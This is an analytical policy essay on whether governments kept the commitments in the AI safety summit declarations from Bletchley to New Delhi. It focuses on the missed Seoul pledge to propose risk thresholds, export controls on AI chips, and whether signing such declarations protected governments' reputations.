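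No government promises in the five documents to slow the development of frontier AI, to cap the size or abilities of a model, or to share a frontier model with anybody. The signatories did hope to share benefits, datasets and some information about models. At Bletchley they also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Building data centres as fast as possible therefore does not violate any of the five documents.

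### Undertakings that governments kept

Governments met again in 2024 and also carried out several of their more definite commitments. The Seoul ministers looked forward to the final international scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit, and CSIS records that it came out a week ahead. The Seoul leaders also wanted a network of safety institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, members presented findings from a joint testing exercise and announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound). The Paris signatories wanted the UN Global Dialogue, which has since held its first session.

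These undertakings required governments to hold meetings, pay researchers and publish findings. A government could do all of that without agreeing with any other government about which AI systems are too dangerous. In one paragraph, the Seoul ministers aimed at such an agreement.

### The thresholds that were due before Paris

In discussions of AI risk, a threshold is a point fixed in advance at which somebody has to test a model further, add safeguards, or stop. The ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU wrote in paragraph W3 of their statement that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which was less than nine months away.

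This is the only passage in the five documents that combines a definite product, a list of participants and a deadline. Even here, the ministers undertook only to produce proposals for thresholds, which they described as an ambition.

Officials and journalists soon made W3 sound firmer. In a press release of the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the British government described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described 27 nations and the EU as setting "red lines on AI risk". The press release described the ambition accurately further down, but few people read that far. The governments' failure looks much larger when measured against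 the headline than against W3.

The OECD did most of the visible work. In *Seeking your views*, a public consultation with a deadline of 10 September 2024, it asked whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate and what governments should require of systems that crossed one. It then surveyed experts, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) later published the full results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, giving their views on 98 statements.

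The survey distinguished several kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold depends on how much computation a developer used to train the model. Outsiders can check it fairly easily, but it is only a rough guide to danger.
- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and what safeguards would be adequate.
- A risk threshold depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Aviation has thresholds of this kind: American regulators want the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.
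- A red line is an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

The experts broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that authorities should be able to enforce them. They disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, how many tiers there should be, and how to justify any particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had not asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate at all, so the survey may have implied that they were. The statements mostly concerned how to set thresholds rather than where to put them, so the answers could inform proposals but not replace them.

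According to the summary in OECD (2025), some of the experts who saw the team's early results on 14 November distinguished between how much risk a system poses, which is an empirical question, and how much risk to tolerate, which is a normative one. Scientists can study the first question, but the second needs people with political authority, so the ministers could not have delegated the whole of W3 to a survey.

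Six days later the International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office had coordinated the statement with Britain, and the institutes planned to discuss how to take it further before the Paris summit. The statement sets out six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. It mentions thresholds once, as an example of what an assessor might measure risk against. The institutes set no thresholds and left each member free to apply and adapt assessments as it saw fit.

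By January 2025 even supporters of the summits seem to have stopped expecting much from W3. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wanted the Paris summit to hold participants to their earlier promises. They listed the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific report and the network of institutes for follow-up, but not the governments' proposals on thresholds. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission, since Robert Trager, one of the five writers, also co-wrote the OECD survey.

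On 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session on the subject at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside the city. It was an official side event, and the chair of the summit's working group on safety helped to introduce it. The programme in OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, research groups, the nuclear and aviation fields, the EU's AI Office and the British institute, but no ministers.

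Some participants found it difficult to compare frontier AI with aviation, because frontier AI changes constantly and has little history of accidents to calculate probabilities from. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account, closes with open questions, including what anyone should do when a system crosses a threshold. It says the discussions "started this urgent process", although the ministers had hoped to have proposals by then.

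The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris Statement does not mention thresholds. Of the 27 countries behind W3, 21 signed the statement, as did the EU. Transformer wrote that the summit ignored the Seoul commitments entirely. That is true of the statement but slightly unfair to the summit, given where and when the side event took place.

Others continued to work on thresholds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* in March 2025. Schuett and colleagues, publishing in August, six months after the deadline, still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". In September campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international political agreement, according to a post on the OECD's AI site. The Seoul signatories do not appear to have published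 any joint proposals.

The EU is a partial exception. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on the developer. But EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued W3, so the promise cannot have led to it.

Governments therefore kept the first half of W3, since officials, companies and academics did collaborate, but missed the second. The difficulty of the subject explains part of this, since experts who cannot agree on how to justify a threshold are unlikely to give ministers a finished one. But there was an easier option. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the Paris summit, had called for interim thresholds, "even if imperfect", which governments would then revise. The ministers could have published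 a rough draft or asked for another year, but they let the date pass without comment.

France had the most to answer for, because it had signed W3 and hosted the summit for which the proposals were due. It may have been constrained. According to RUSI, The Times reported that the United States had insisted that the statement avoid existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The published text mentions both the environment and the United Nations, so either the report was wrong or France gave way only on existential risk. Either way, the statement could have included a threshold for AI helping terrorists make a chemical weapon without mentioning human extinction.

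### What four governments did

The broader accusation is that governments raced to lead in AI while talking about safety. The table lists some of what four governments said, decided and did. It divides the United States by president because an administration can be hypocritical only about positions it endorsed.

| Government | Talk | Decisions | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Biden | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul | Made leadership in AI a national security aim, October 2024 | Launched the network of safety institutes, November 2024; tightened chip controls on China, December 2024 |
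| United States, Trump | Refused to sign in Paris; endorsed the New Delhi text | Ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance, January 2025 | Restricted chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul; refused in Paris; endorsed the New Delhi text | Renamed its safety institute a security institute, February 2025 | Worked with the EU and the OECD on risk assessment and thresholds, 2024–25 |
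| France | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris | Made innovation and investment central to its own summit | Announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, February 2025 |
| China | Signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi | Proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Set up its own counterpart to the safety institutes, by February 2025 |

The Biden administration's national security memorandum of October 2024 combined AI safety with competition against China. The administration looks like the easiest government to accuse of contradicting its declarations, because it signed three safety texts in seven months and then did its best to stay ahead of China. In the memorandum, however, President Biden both told agencies to keep the United States in front and gave the American AI Safety Institute the task of testing frontier models that companies submitted voluntarily.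 The Bletchley signatories had this kind of testing in mind when they wrote of "tools for safety testing" and "relevant public sector capability".

The chip controls are harder to reconcile with the Bletchley declaration, whose signatories resolved to work together "in an inclusive manner", because the United States was trying to stop China from making advanced chips. But the United States had imposed its first sweeping controls in October 2022, a year before Bletchley. China knew about them when it signed, and can hardly have understood the declaration as a promise to lift them. A government may also sincerely want to discuss safety with a rival while wanting that rival to have fewer chips.

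The Trump administration's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI is easier to criticize, because governments had agreed at Bletchley to build "risk-based policies" and the order was the main American one. But Trump had not signed the Bletchley text, and what his administration said was consistent with what it did. His officials did not pretend to agree with the text. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration.

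France comes closer to contradicting itself. The €109 billion was an announcement of private investment, according to RUSI, so it lies somewhere between talk and action until investors spend the money. France broke no promise by seeking it. But France and the other Bletchley signatories had given "the acceleration of investment in technology" as a reason that understanding the risks was urgent. By that reasoning, a government that attracts very large new investment should give the risks more attention, but the French organisers gave them less at Paris. The summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

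Even so, France had by then largely stopped professing concern about those risks. It was a small hypocrisy to praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits in the Paris Statement while leaving out what was requested at one of them.

If there is a gap between Britain's declarations and its conduct, it is that Britain did more than it declared, so counting signatures and slogans would give almost the opposite of the right picture. It refused to sign in Paris and dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, yet it had done more than any other government to keep the work on thresholds going.

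Chinese leaders mix ambition and caution much as the Bletchley signatories did. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to master advanced chips and basic software, and in the same session warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". In July 2023, before any of the summits, regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reads this as one sign that Beijing relaxes rules to help its companies compete, but calls the evidence circumstantial because outsiders cannot observe how Chinese officials make these decisions.

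### Access for all countries, after New Delhi

The sharpest conflict in the record is over access to AI resources, not safety. In February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text, in which the signatories recognised the importance of more affordable and wider access to the resources "critical to enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI".

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such data centres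 had allowed Chinese developers to use American chips without importing them.

Neither government broke a promise. Recognising the importance of something only states a belief, and the accompanying charter on access is voluntary and operates "while respecting national laws", which would include export laws. But hypocrisy only requires professing a value and acting against it, and within nine months both governments had professed support for wider access for all countries and moved to restrict it.

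The American case is the stronger of the two. The same administration endorsed the text and made the rule, which extends a four-year-old policy of denying chips to China. The administration also faced conflicting pressures of the kind that Lipson's definition of organized hypocrisy requires. Many governments at New Delhi wanted access to computing power, while officials in Washington wanted to keep some of it from China.

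China's measure is still a proposal. It exempts technology that developers have already made public, and leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. But it fits awkwardly with China's earlier statements. In July 2023 its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of creating technological barriers, and at Bletchley its delegate, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. If the final controls are narrow, there will be little inconsistency between them and these statements.

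### The critics, and what the texts asked for

Csernatoni, Simon Chesterman and Abiri all see a gap between words and deeds, but they are not all comparing the same things. Csernatoni wanted enforceable rules, but she conceded that the governments at Bletchley had not aimed for the rules needed to pause frontier development. On her own account, then, the gap is between the declaration and what she thought the danger required, not between the declaration and what the governments did.

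Chesterman's Just Security essay does not discuss the summits. His best argument is that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those with the most interest have the least leverage. This is a reason to expect weak declarations, but it gives no particular reason to expect governments to break them.

Abiri argues that American and Chinese leaders have come to see regulation as something a country must give up to win a race. In his account, each power fears that a binding limit would hold it back more than its rival, so negotiators defer or dilute concrete constraints. He observes that the Bletchley Declaration contains only one binding commitment, to meet again. The signatories in fact said only that they looked forward to meeting, which is not binding either, but this does not weaken his point.

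However, this point undercuts Abiri's claim of a contradiction. If he is right that the race weakened the declaration before anybody signed it, then governments consistently put national advantage first, both when they drafted the text and when they made policy. All that remains of his complaint is the contrast between general professions of "responsible AI" and national strategies that put speed ahead of it.

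Defenders of the governments can therefore reply that they complied with texts that required little. The declarations would then be shallow agreements of the kind that Downs and his co-authors described. This reply is correct about investment, chips and permissive regulation, which make up most of what critics cite. But it is weaker given that the governments' own officials wrote the texts, and they should not get much credit for complying with wording they chose that nobody could violate. Nor can a government that tells its public it has agreed to "set thresholds" fairly defend itself nine months later by pointing to the word "ambition" in paragraph W3.

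That paragraph contains the only safety promise the governments clearly failed to keep, and it was a modest one. To call the failure hypocrisy, a critic would need evidence that some signatory kept professing support for shared thresholds while working to prevent them. The silence at Paris looks more like governments dropping a task that had become difficult and unfashionable. Hypocrisy in the stricter sense is easier to find at New Delhi. The United States endorsed wider access to AI for all countries there, and within the year it tightened its limits on one of them.

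## Whether signing spared governments a reputational cost

Even if the United States was hypocritical to endorse the New Delhi declaration, critics still have to show that it benefited from doing so. They usually argue that signing protects a government's reputation and so leaves it freer to compete. Two events test this argument. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris, and the United States endorsed the one in New Delhi a day after a senior official had rejected global governance of AI.

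### Three premises and an invented example

The argument depends on three premises: that a government that openly refused to sign would have lost standing with somebody whose opinion it valued, that signing reduced that loss, and that the reduction changed how hard the government competed in AI.

To illustrate how the premises fit together, suppose a government will race to lead in AI only if it gains more from racing than it loses in reputation. Using invented numbers, say it loses 8 if it races without having signed a declaration, and 4 if it has signed one.

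| Gain from racing | Without a signature (loss of 8) | With a signature (loss of 4) | Did signing change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Holds back | Holds back | No |
| 5 | Holds back | Races | Yes |
| 20 | Races | Races | No |

With these numbers, a signature affects the race only when a government's gain is between 4 and 8. The critics are therefore right about the government that gains 5 but wrong about the one that gains 20, even though signing saved both the same amount of embarrassment.

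Real governments also choose how hard to race. Suppose a government can take a series of steps that benefit it by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each step damages its reputation by 5. It will take the first three. If signing halves the damage from each step to 2.5, it will take the fourth as well. So a government that would have raced anyway might race harder because it signed. But this happens only if each further step does further damage to its reputation. If people think as badly of a government for building one giant data centre as for building ten, signing will not affect how many it builds.

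Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, but the example shows what to look for: a penalty for refusing to sign, and a government that valued leading in AI little enough for the penalty to matter.

### Why arms exporters signed

The best evidence that governments fear refusing to sign comes from the arms trade. In *Dangerous Trade*, the political scientist Jennifer Erickson asked why large exporters promised not to sell weapons to governments that abuse human rights, when doing so could cost them sales. She discussed her findings with three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 14* (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017).

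Erickson conducted 67 interviews with officials, campaigners, arms companies and experts, mainly in Belgium, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Without prompting, they brought up how other governments would see their country. They remembered the praise states had won for joining the 1997 ban on land mines. European officials did not want others to group them with the United States, which until late 2009 was the only country to vote formally against an arms trade treaty. They expected the new rules to cost money and doubted the rules would do much to reduce conflict or abuse abroad.

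Erickson also studied the exports of 22 leading suppliers from 1981 to 2010 and found that governments mostly did not keep their promises. The worst abusers of human rights appeared to receive a somewhat smaller share of small arms in the mid-2000s, but that pattern disappeared in her regression analysis. Some of the promises resembled the AI declarations. The EU's 1998 code of conduct on arms exports, for example, was a political commitment with no legal force until 2008.

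In the arms trade, governments expected that refusing to sign would damage their standing, and they signed partly to avoid that. This does not establish the third premise. Erickson argued that exporters generally pursued their material interests after signing, but did not argue that signing led them to sell more. In terms of the invented example, their gain was closer to 20 than to 5.

One reviewer, Joshua Busby, suggested that exporters might have had practical reasons for restraint, since weapons sold carelessly can later harm the seller, as when Iraq used British arms against British soldiers. Erickson replied that the people she interviewed had not expected the rules to bring such benefits. In *Dangerous Trade*, a summary of a talk by Erickson, Weaver reports that neither public pressure nor concern for human rights adequately explained the change. Erickson's evidence is thinnest for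 the United States, the largest exporter, which accounts for only five of her interviews, compared with 18 in Belgium.

Erickson expected reputational damage to matter most to democracies that present themselves as defenders of human rights and to states that build their foreign policy around international institutions. She argued that the United States does the latter less and so was less vulnerable. China and Russia did not share the treaty's idea of human rights, so they felt less pressure to support it, but they abstained rather than take the blame for blocking it.

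If the same pattern holds for AI, Britain should have been among the governments that stood to lose the most by refusing to sign a declaration, because it had hosted the first summit and presented itself as a leader on safety. The United States should have had less to lose.

Erickson found that governments faced a different pressure at home. The public rarely noticed arms policy, but a scandal over a particular sale could embarrass a government, especially where campaigners were active and the government published its exports. Officials then took more care over sales that might attract attention, although voters seldom punished anyone directly. AI has plenty of campaigners, but they have less material for a scandal because governments publish nothing comparable to an arms sales register about how they carry out the summit declarations.

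### What different audiences wanted

The same act may raise a government's standing with one group and lower it with another. Researchers and campaigners worried about frontier AI want limits on it. Technology companies mostly want light regulation. Many developing countries want affordable access to AI, and allies want a partner whose policy they can predict. The accusation that declarations calm public fears is mainly about voters.

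American voters do have such fears. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

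A declaration on safe AI might be expected to reassure those people. But seven months after the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was handling AI and 67 per cent disapproved. If the signature was meant to protect his standing with the public, it appears to have done little. However, the published results do not mention the summits or show what his rating would have been had he again refused to sign, and many people probably judged his AI policy by their general opinion of him.

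Public disapproval does not necessarily hurt a government either. When the pollsters asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to switch parties over it.

Voters' complaints are also more domestic than the summits' agenda. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the administration was letting companies do whatever they wanted, a complaint that no declaration on international cooperation would have addressed.

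### The refusal in Paris

Britain was cautious in explaining why it refused to sign the Paris declaration. The prime minister's spokesperson first said the government would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national ...", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The government then said it agreed with much of the declaration but found it unclear about global governance and too weak on national security.

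Officials also pointed to what Britain had signed in Paris, including a coalition for sustainable AI. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the United States, the spokesperson claimed not to know the American position. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Downing Street insisted the decision "isn't about the US". These answers suggest that officials expected some embarrassment, since a government indifferent to its reputation would have had less reason to list its other signatures or deny following Washington.

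The American delegation gave no immediate reason for not signing, but Vice President JD Vance offered several in his speech on the last day of the summit (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said his administration would keep American AI the worldwide standard, oppose excessive regulation, keep AI free of what he called ideological bias, and make sure that AI created jobs for American workers. He invited other countries to follow the American model and warned them against tighter rules for American technology companies. CSIS adds that the United States reportedly thought the declaration emphasized multilateralism too much.

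Vance did not soften the refusal to sign. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, according to The Washington Times (2025). He was also addressing an audience at home, and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". Refusing to sign can improve the reputation of a government that values the good opinion of business.

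Britain's refusal to sign caused more disappointment than the American one because people had expected more of Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned that the decision could appear to damage Britain's leading role in AI collaboration. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, found the American refusal unsurprising but wondered whether Britain objected to anything in the text or was only trying to please Trump and American investors. Her two reactions fit Erickson's argument that people judge a government against the image it has promoted.

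Britain's refusal to sign also had supporters. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, thought the money and institutions announced in Paris mattered far more than the communiqué.

Many of the people most worried about frontier AI would not have given either government credit for signing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged countries to reject the declaration as vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the text failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits. Among these critics, signing might have hurt a government's reputation more than refusing.

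A lasting penalty is hard to find. British parliamentarians kept asking about the decision not to sign, which a minister explained on 26 February 2025 in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025). On 24 July another minister, responsible for gambling and heritage, repeated that explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords who had raised the matter again that month (Twycross, 2025). Answering occasional questions for five months is a burden, but a government with a standard reply can manage it easily.

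Other governments did not exclude Britain and the United States for refusing to sign. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Britain released a new edition of the international scientific report on AI safety before the New Delhi summit, and the American successor to the AI Safety Institute still convened the international network of such institutes. Both countries were welcome to sign the next declaration. Similarly, China had not signed either Seoul text, but France and India still obtained its signature in Paris.

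The EU moved towards the American position. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green blamed the leading democracies collectively for failing to set out a cooperative approach, and observed that American pressure was pushing the EU towards lighter regulation. The EU had just abandoned its AI Liability Directive, a proposed law that American businesses had criticised. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because the Paris summit had produced so little. They were impatient with the summit series as well as with the governments that had refused to sign.

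This is good evidence that refusing to sign in 2025 brought no large public penalty, but weaker evidence that it brought no penalty at all. The United States and Europe were quarrelling over steel and aluminium tariffs that week, so a cooler relationship would be hard to attribute to the AI declaration. Allies might also have quietly consulted Britain less about later drafts. Neither Britain nor the United States was alone in refusing, whereas much of the fear in Mantilla's and Erickson's cases was of standing alone or in bad company.

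Paris may also be a poor guide to what would have happened at Bletchley. The 2023 text warned of catastrophe, 28 countries supported it, and safety campaigners were enthusiastic. A government that refused to sign would have had to explain why it would not even acknowledge the danger. The penalty for refusing might have been larger than in Paris, but it can't be measured because no government that attended Bletchley is known to have refused.

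### Refusing and signing in New Delhi

A year after Paris, the United States did sign the New Delhi summit's declaration, which came out on 21 February 2026. The day before, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported the remark before the declaration was released.

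In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios introduced the remark as something the administration had said many times. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up an atmosphere of fear. He approved of the summits' turn from safety to action and impact, but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic". He also advised other countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic".

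If signing protects a government by hiding its unwillingness to accept limits, this signature can have hidden very little from other governments, since Kratsios was speaking at their plenary session. Nor does this fit what Mantilla calls deflective cooperation, joining talks to weaken them, because that depends on concealing one's opposition.

People who were not in the hall could still have been misled. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) opened by naming the United States among dozens of countries calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. A reader who saw only that story would have formed too favorable a view of American policy. Floridi expected declarations to reassure this kind of inattentive public. But the protection from one such story is easily lost, and other outlets had reported the rejection the day before.

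Kratsios's speech and the American signature may not conflict. Brookings, a Washington research institute, suggested that the administration might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while rejecting international rules and new governing bodies. The New Delhi text suited that position because it imposed no obligations, so the administration may have had nothing to conceal by signing it.

Critics can answer that the text's harmlessness is their complaint, since governments get credit for supporting it without giving anything up. But if everyone knows that signing requires no sacrifice, they learn little about a government from its signature, and its reputation should improve very little. The critics therefore need an audience that values the signature without knowing how little the government gave up, and delegates who had just listened to Kratsios are unlikely to be that audience.

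The more likely American motive was commercial. Kratsios had come to New Delhi to promote exports of American chips, models and computing services. He announced a programme to work with other countries' leading AI companies, new financing for developing countries, and a technical branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service. Many of the governments he hoped would become customers were endorsing India's text, and refusing to sign would have offended them and India for no obvious benefit. No American official is on record giving this reason, so it remains an inference. If it is correct, signing helped the country's reputation as a trading partner rather than as a careful developer of frontier AI.

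The American record also counts against the third premise. The same administration refused one declaration and endorsed the next, and it competed hard throughout. In the summer of 2025, between the two summits, it published an AI Action Plan that Kratsios described as a strategy for winning the AI race. By his figures, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The administration did not need to sign a declaration to pursue the lead, and nothing suggests that it tried harder after endorsing one.

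The United States therefore closely matches the invented government with a gain of 20. It is also an easy case for anyone who doubts the critics, because it has more to gain from AI than almost any other country and, on Erickson's account, less to fear from foreign disapproval. The government with a gain of 5 would probably be a smaller one that depends on its allies' goodwill and has doubts at home about an expensive AI programme. Such a government may exist, but none has been documented.

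### Do people punish hypocrisy?

Signing can also do more harm to a government's reputation in the end if people resent a broken promise more than an honest refusal. Experiments on foreign policy give some indication of how likely this is.

In August and September 2021, 2,452 American adults took part in an online experiment on whataboutism, the practice of answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's misconduct. They read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it mistreated refugees. That government was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In each story, the United States condemned the conduct and threatened to punish it. The accused government then declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or pointed to American misconduct that independent fact-checkers had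 confirmed.

Among participants who read about American misconduct, approval of their own government's conduct was 18 percentage points lower than among those who read "no comment", and support for sanctions was 10 points lower. Recent, similar misconduct had the largest effect. Similar misconduct from decades earlier lowered approval by 13 points and support for sanctions by 9, while unrelated misconduct lowered approval by 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions. The reply was about as effective from Russia as from Germany. In a second experiment, with 3,200 adults in January 2022, the United States responded by dismissing the charge, admitting fault or justifying itself. None of these responses reliably restored support.

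Hypocrisy can therefore harm a government, but the harm may come later and in another form. If a government signed a safety declaration, ignored it and then criticised a rival's reckless AI project, its own public might not support it once the rival pointed to the declaration.

The results also raise doubts about how much signing protects a government's reputation. The accused government in these stories reduced Americans' support for punishing it without signing anything, by changing the subject. A government accused of racing to build AI can say that others are racing too. President Trump has made a related argument against a slowdown, saying that China would gain an advantage. If excuses like these work, governments have less need for declarations to protect their reputations.

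How far the numbers apply to AI is uncertain. The invented stories described serious wrongs, and participants learned that the charges were true, but few promises in the AI declarations are clear enough for a fact-checker to confirm a breach. The experiments also measured people's opinions about a foreign policy immediately after they read a short text, not their votes months later.

*Strategies of Contestation* describes a survey experiment closer to the case of a government that breaks its own commitments. The experiment covered violations of international rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. Governments could reduce the public backlash by choosing their reply well, although their supporters' views on foreign policy limited which replies they could choose.

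A government accused of breaking a rule may find it especially useful to argue that the rule does not apply. In experiments on military aggression and human rights abuses, Americans became less willing to punish a foreign government if it denied the charge or disputed that the law covered its case. A rebuttal from an international organisation fully cancelled the effect of the denial but was less effective against the legal argument. Phrases such as "as appropriate" in the AI declarations make that argument easy, and no international body has the task of rebutting it.

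If exposure does hurt, signing is a gamble. The invented government gains 5 from racing and loses only 4 once it has signed. If there is a one in four chance that somebody exposes the contradiction, and exposure raises the loss to 12, the expected loss is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6. This is more than the gain of 5, so the government does not race even though it has signed.

Vague wording makes a broken promise harder to expose, which gives a calculating government a reason to prefer it. But a vague promise may also reassure fewer people. Researchers could test this by describing the same ambitious national AI programme to three groups of voters. They would tell one group that the government had refused to sign a safety declaration, another that it had signed a vague one, and a third that it had signed a precise one and missed the deadline. If signing the vague declaration won no more approval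 than refusing to sign, it would not have protected the government's reputation with those voters.

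## Rival explanations of the gap between words and deeds

If signing did little to protect a government's reputation, the gap between the declarations and what followed may have other causes. New leaders may have dropped their predecessors' promises. Governments may have meant what they said but lacked the means to do more. Hosts may have cared mainly about their own industries. Or the declarations may still help to change what governments do, in which case critics are judging them too soon.

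### New leaders, old promises

When Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, neither was led by the person who had endorsed the earlier texts. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul, lost a general election six weeks after Seoul. Joe Biden left office three weeks before the Paris summit. The British government also makes this distinction on its website, where a notice on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), as on other papers of the period, attributes it to "the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government".

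A new leader can drop a declaration simply by losing interest in it. This explanation is strong in the American case, since elections are supposed to allow President Trump's policy to differ from Biden's.

The British case is harder to explain this way. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Sunak's government held the first safety summit but refrained from regulating the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so by mid-2025. The new government therefore made a stronger promise than Sunak's but acted much as his had, so the gap between promise and conduct arose within a single government.

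Several other leaders stayed in office throughout. Emmanuel Macron was president of France when its ministers took on the task of proposing risk thresholds (paragraph W3) and when he hosted a summit that did not address it. Elections in London and Washington therefore cannot fully explain why the remaining signatories let the deadline pass without comment. They may explain part of it, since most of the leading developers are American and thresholds would have been worth much less without American support.

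American practice also changed less than American rhetoric, so the change of president explains what the United States said about AI better than what its officials did. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order does not mention testing, and it is unclear whether it will connect with the centre's work. Still, an administration that had dismissed talk of safety in Paris was extending the testing its predecessor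 had begun.

### Willing but unable

In 2023 hardly any government could examine a frontier model for itself. Officials who sincerely wanted to reduce the risks might reasonably have hired people who could measure them before writing rules. On this view, the declarations were vague because nobody yet knew what to promise, and the evidence of good faith is what governments built.

The AI summits produced a good deal. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued a week after Bletchley, ministers described the new British AI Safety Institute, a scientific report that Yoshua Bengio would lead, and a plan for testing frontier models before and after release. Participating countries committed to public evaluation and research "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

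Most of this survives. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests models, and in December 2025 it extended its work with Google DeepMind from testing to joint research (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). The network of institutes was still meeting in February 2026. The scientific report appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025, and a second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. Governments that wanted only to sign a declaration would have had little reason to keep funding all this.

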